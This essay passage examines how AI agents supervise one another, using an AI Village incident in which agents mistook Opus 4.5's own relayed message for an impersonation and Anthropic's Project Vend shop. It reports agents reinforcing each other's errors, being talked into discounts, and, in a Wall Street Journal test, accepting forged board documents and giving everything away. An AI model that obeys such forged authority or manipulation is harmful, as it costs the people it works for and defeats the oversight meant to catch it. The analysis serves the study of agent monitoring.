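In August 2026, after Opus 4.6 had borrowed 5,000 mana, someone stole the key to its Manifold account from a file that others could read. The thief took 1,765 mana and later returned it. Opus 4.5 had been passing messages between Opus 4.6 and several Manifold users. The next morning, it found a message in its own account asking one of those users to have all the mana sent to the lender. It did not remember writing the message and concluded that someone had impersonated it.

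The best evidence about what happened is *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by an outside reader, floomf2653, with links to time-stamped recordings. The previous afternoon, a user had asked for all of Opus 4.6's mana to go to the lender, and Opus 4.5 had relayed this to the group and to another user. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 told two users about the refusal but forgot to tell the third, so its conversation with that person ended with the request. AI Digest's page presents this explanation as a reader's argument, not an established fact, but the recordings make it much more plausible than a second intrusion.

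GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, was responsible for the agents' wellbeing. It had already told the group that messages about the loan were a coordinated pressure campaign, and had been numbering what it saw as repeats of the same kind of manipulation. About half an hour after that warning, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". Opus 4.5's own message now looked like part of the campaign, and GLM-5.2 accepted that the message was an impersonation.

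A second model from a different family thus reinforced the error instead of catching it. Its training may have given it different blind spots, but it had helped create the story the group used to interpret the evidence. The agents could have compared the suspicious message with the previous afternoon's chat, where Opus 4.5 had relayed the same request. The reader corrected the error by checking the record of events in essentially this way. Another agent that knew only the group's summary would probably also have concluded that the message was an impersonation.

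Kozobarich describes a similar weakness in an experiment outside the Village. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them and then treated their agreement as independent confirmation, but both had relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have controlled. Their answer happened to be right, so it would not have revealed the problem.

### A manager for the shop agent

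Project Vend tested supervision more directly. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had one agent, called Claudius and built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage the stock and prices of a small office shop. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools and a manager called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, received reports and ruled on financial requests.

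After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89%. Some of those customers may have deserved leniency, so the approval rate alone does not prove that the manager judged badly. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue, so the manager had partly replaced discounts and free items with other concessions.

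Both agents missed a legal error when an employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour Cash, the manager, praised the idea and proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. This second opinion brought in a specific fact from outside the agents' discussion, which a search for the relevant law might also have turned up.

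Forged documents fooled the two agents when reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested the shop. A reporter gave Claudius documents in which a fictitious board suspended the powers of the manager, Seymour Cash, and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free. Seymour Cash should have asked the people who ran the business instead of consulting the agent that had brought it the forgery.

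Anthropic concludes that the manager, Seymour Cash, wasn't much help and may have been a hindrance. It says Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots, which "makes sense, given that they're the same underlying model". That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic did not report a trial with a manager from another model family, and it names other causes. It suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice, a tendency that other developers' models could share. Better prompts also solved some of the manager's problems without a change of model, including its habit of exchanging messages with Claudius through the night about "eternal transcendence".

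Another added agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, much of which sold at a profit, and Anthropic credits the clear separation between its job and Claudius's. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has kept a hierarchy in its later businesses, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Dividing work this way can help even if no agent is good at finding another's errors.

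According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a required procedure for new product requests. Claudius had tended to answer at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it check both with its research tools first, which usually led to higher prices and longer, more realistic waits. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so it is impossible to tell from the shop's accounts how much the procedure contributed. But it gave Claudius suppliers' actual prices and delivery times, which Seymour Cash could not have learned from Claudius's reports.
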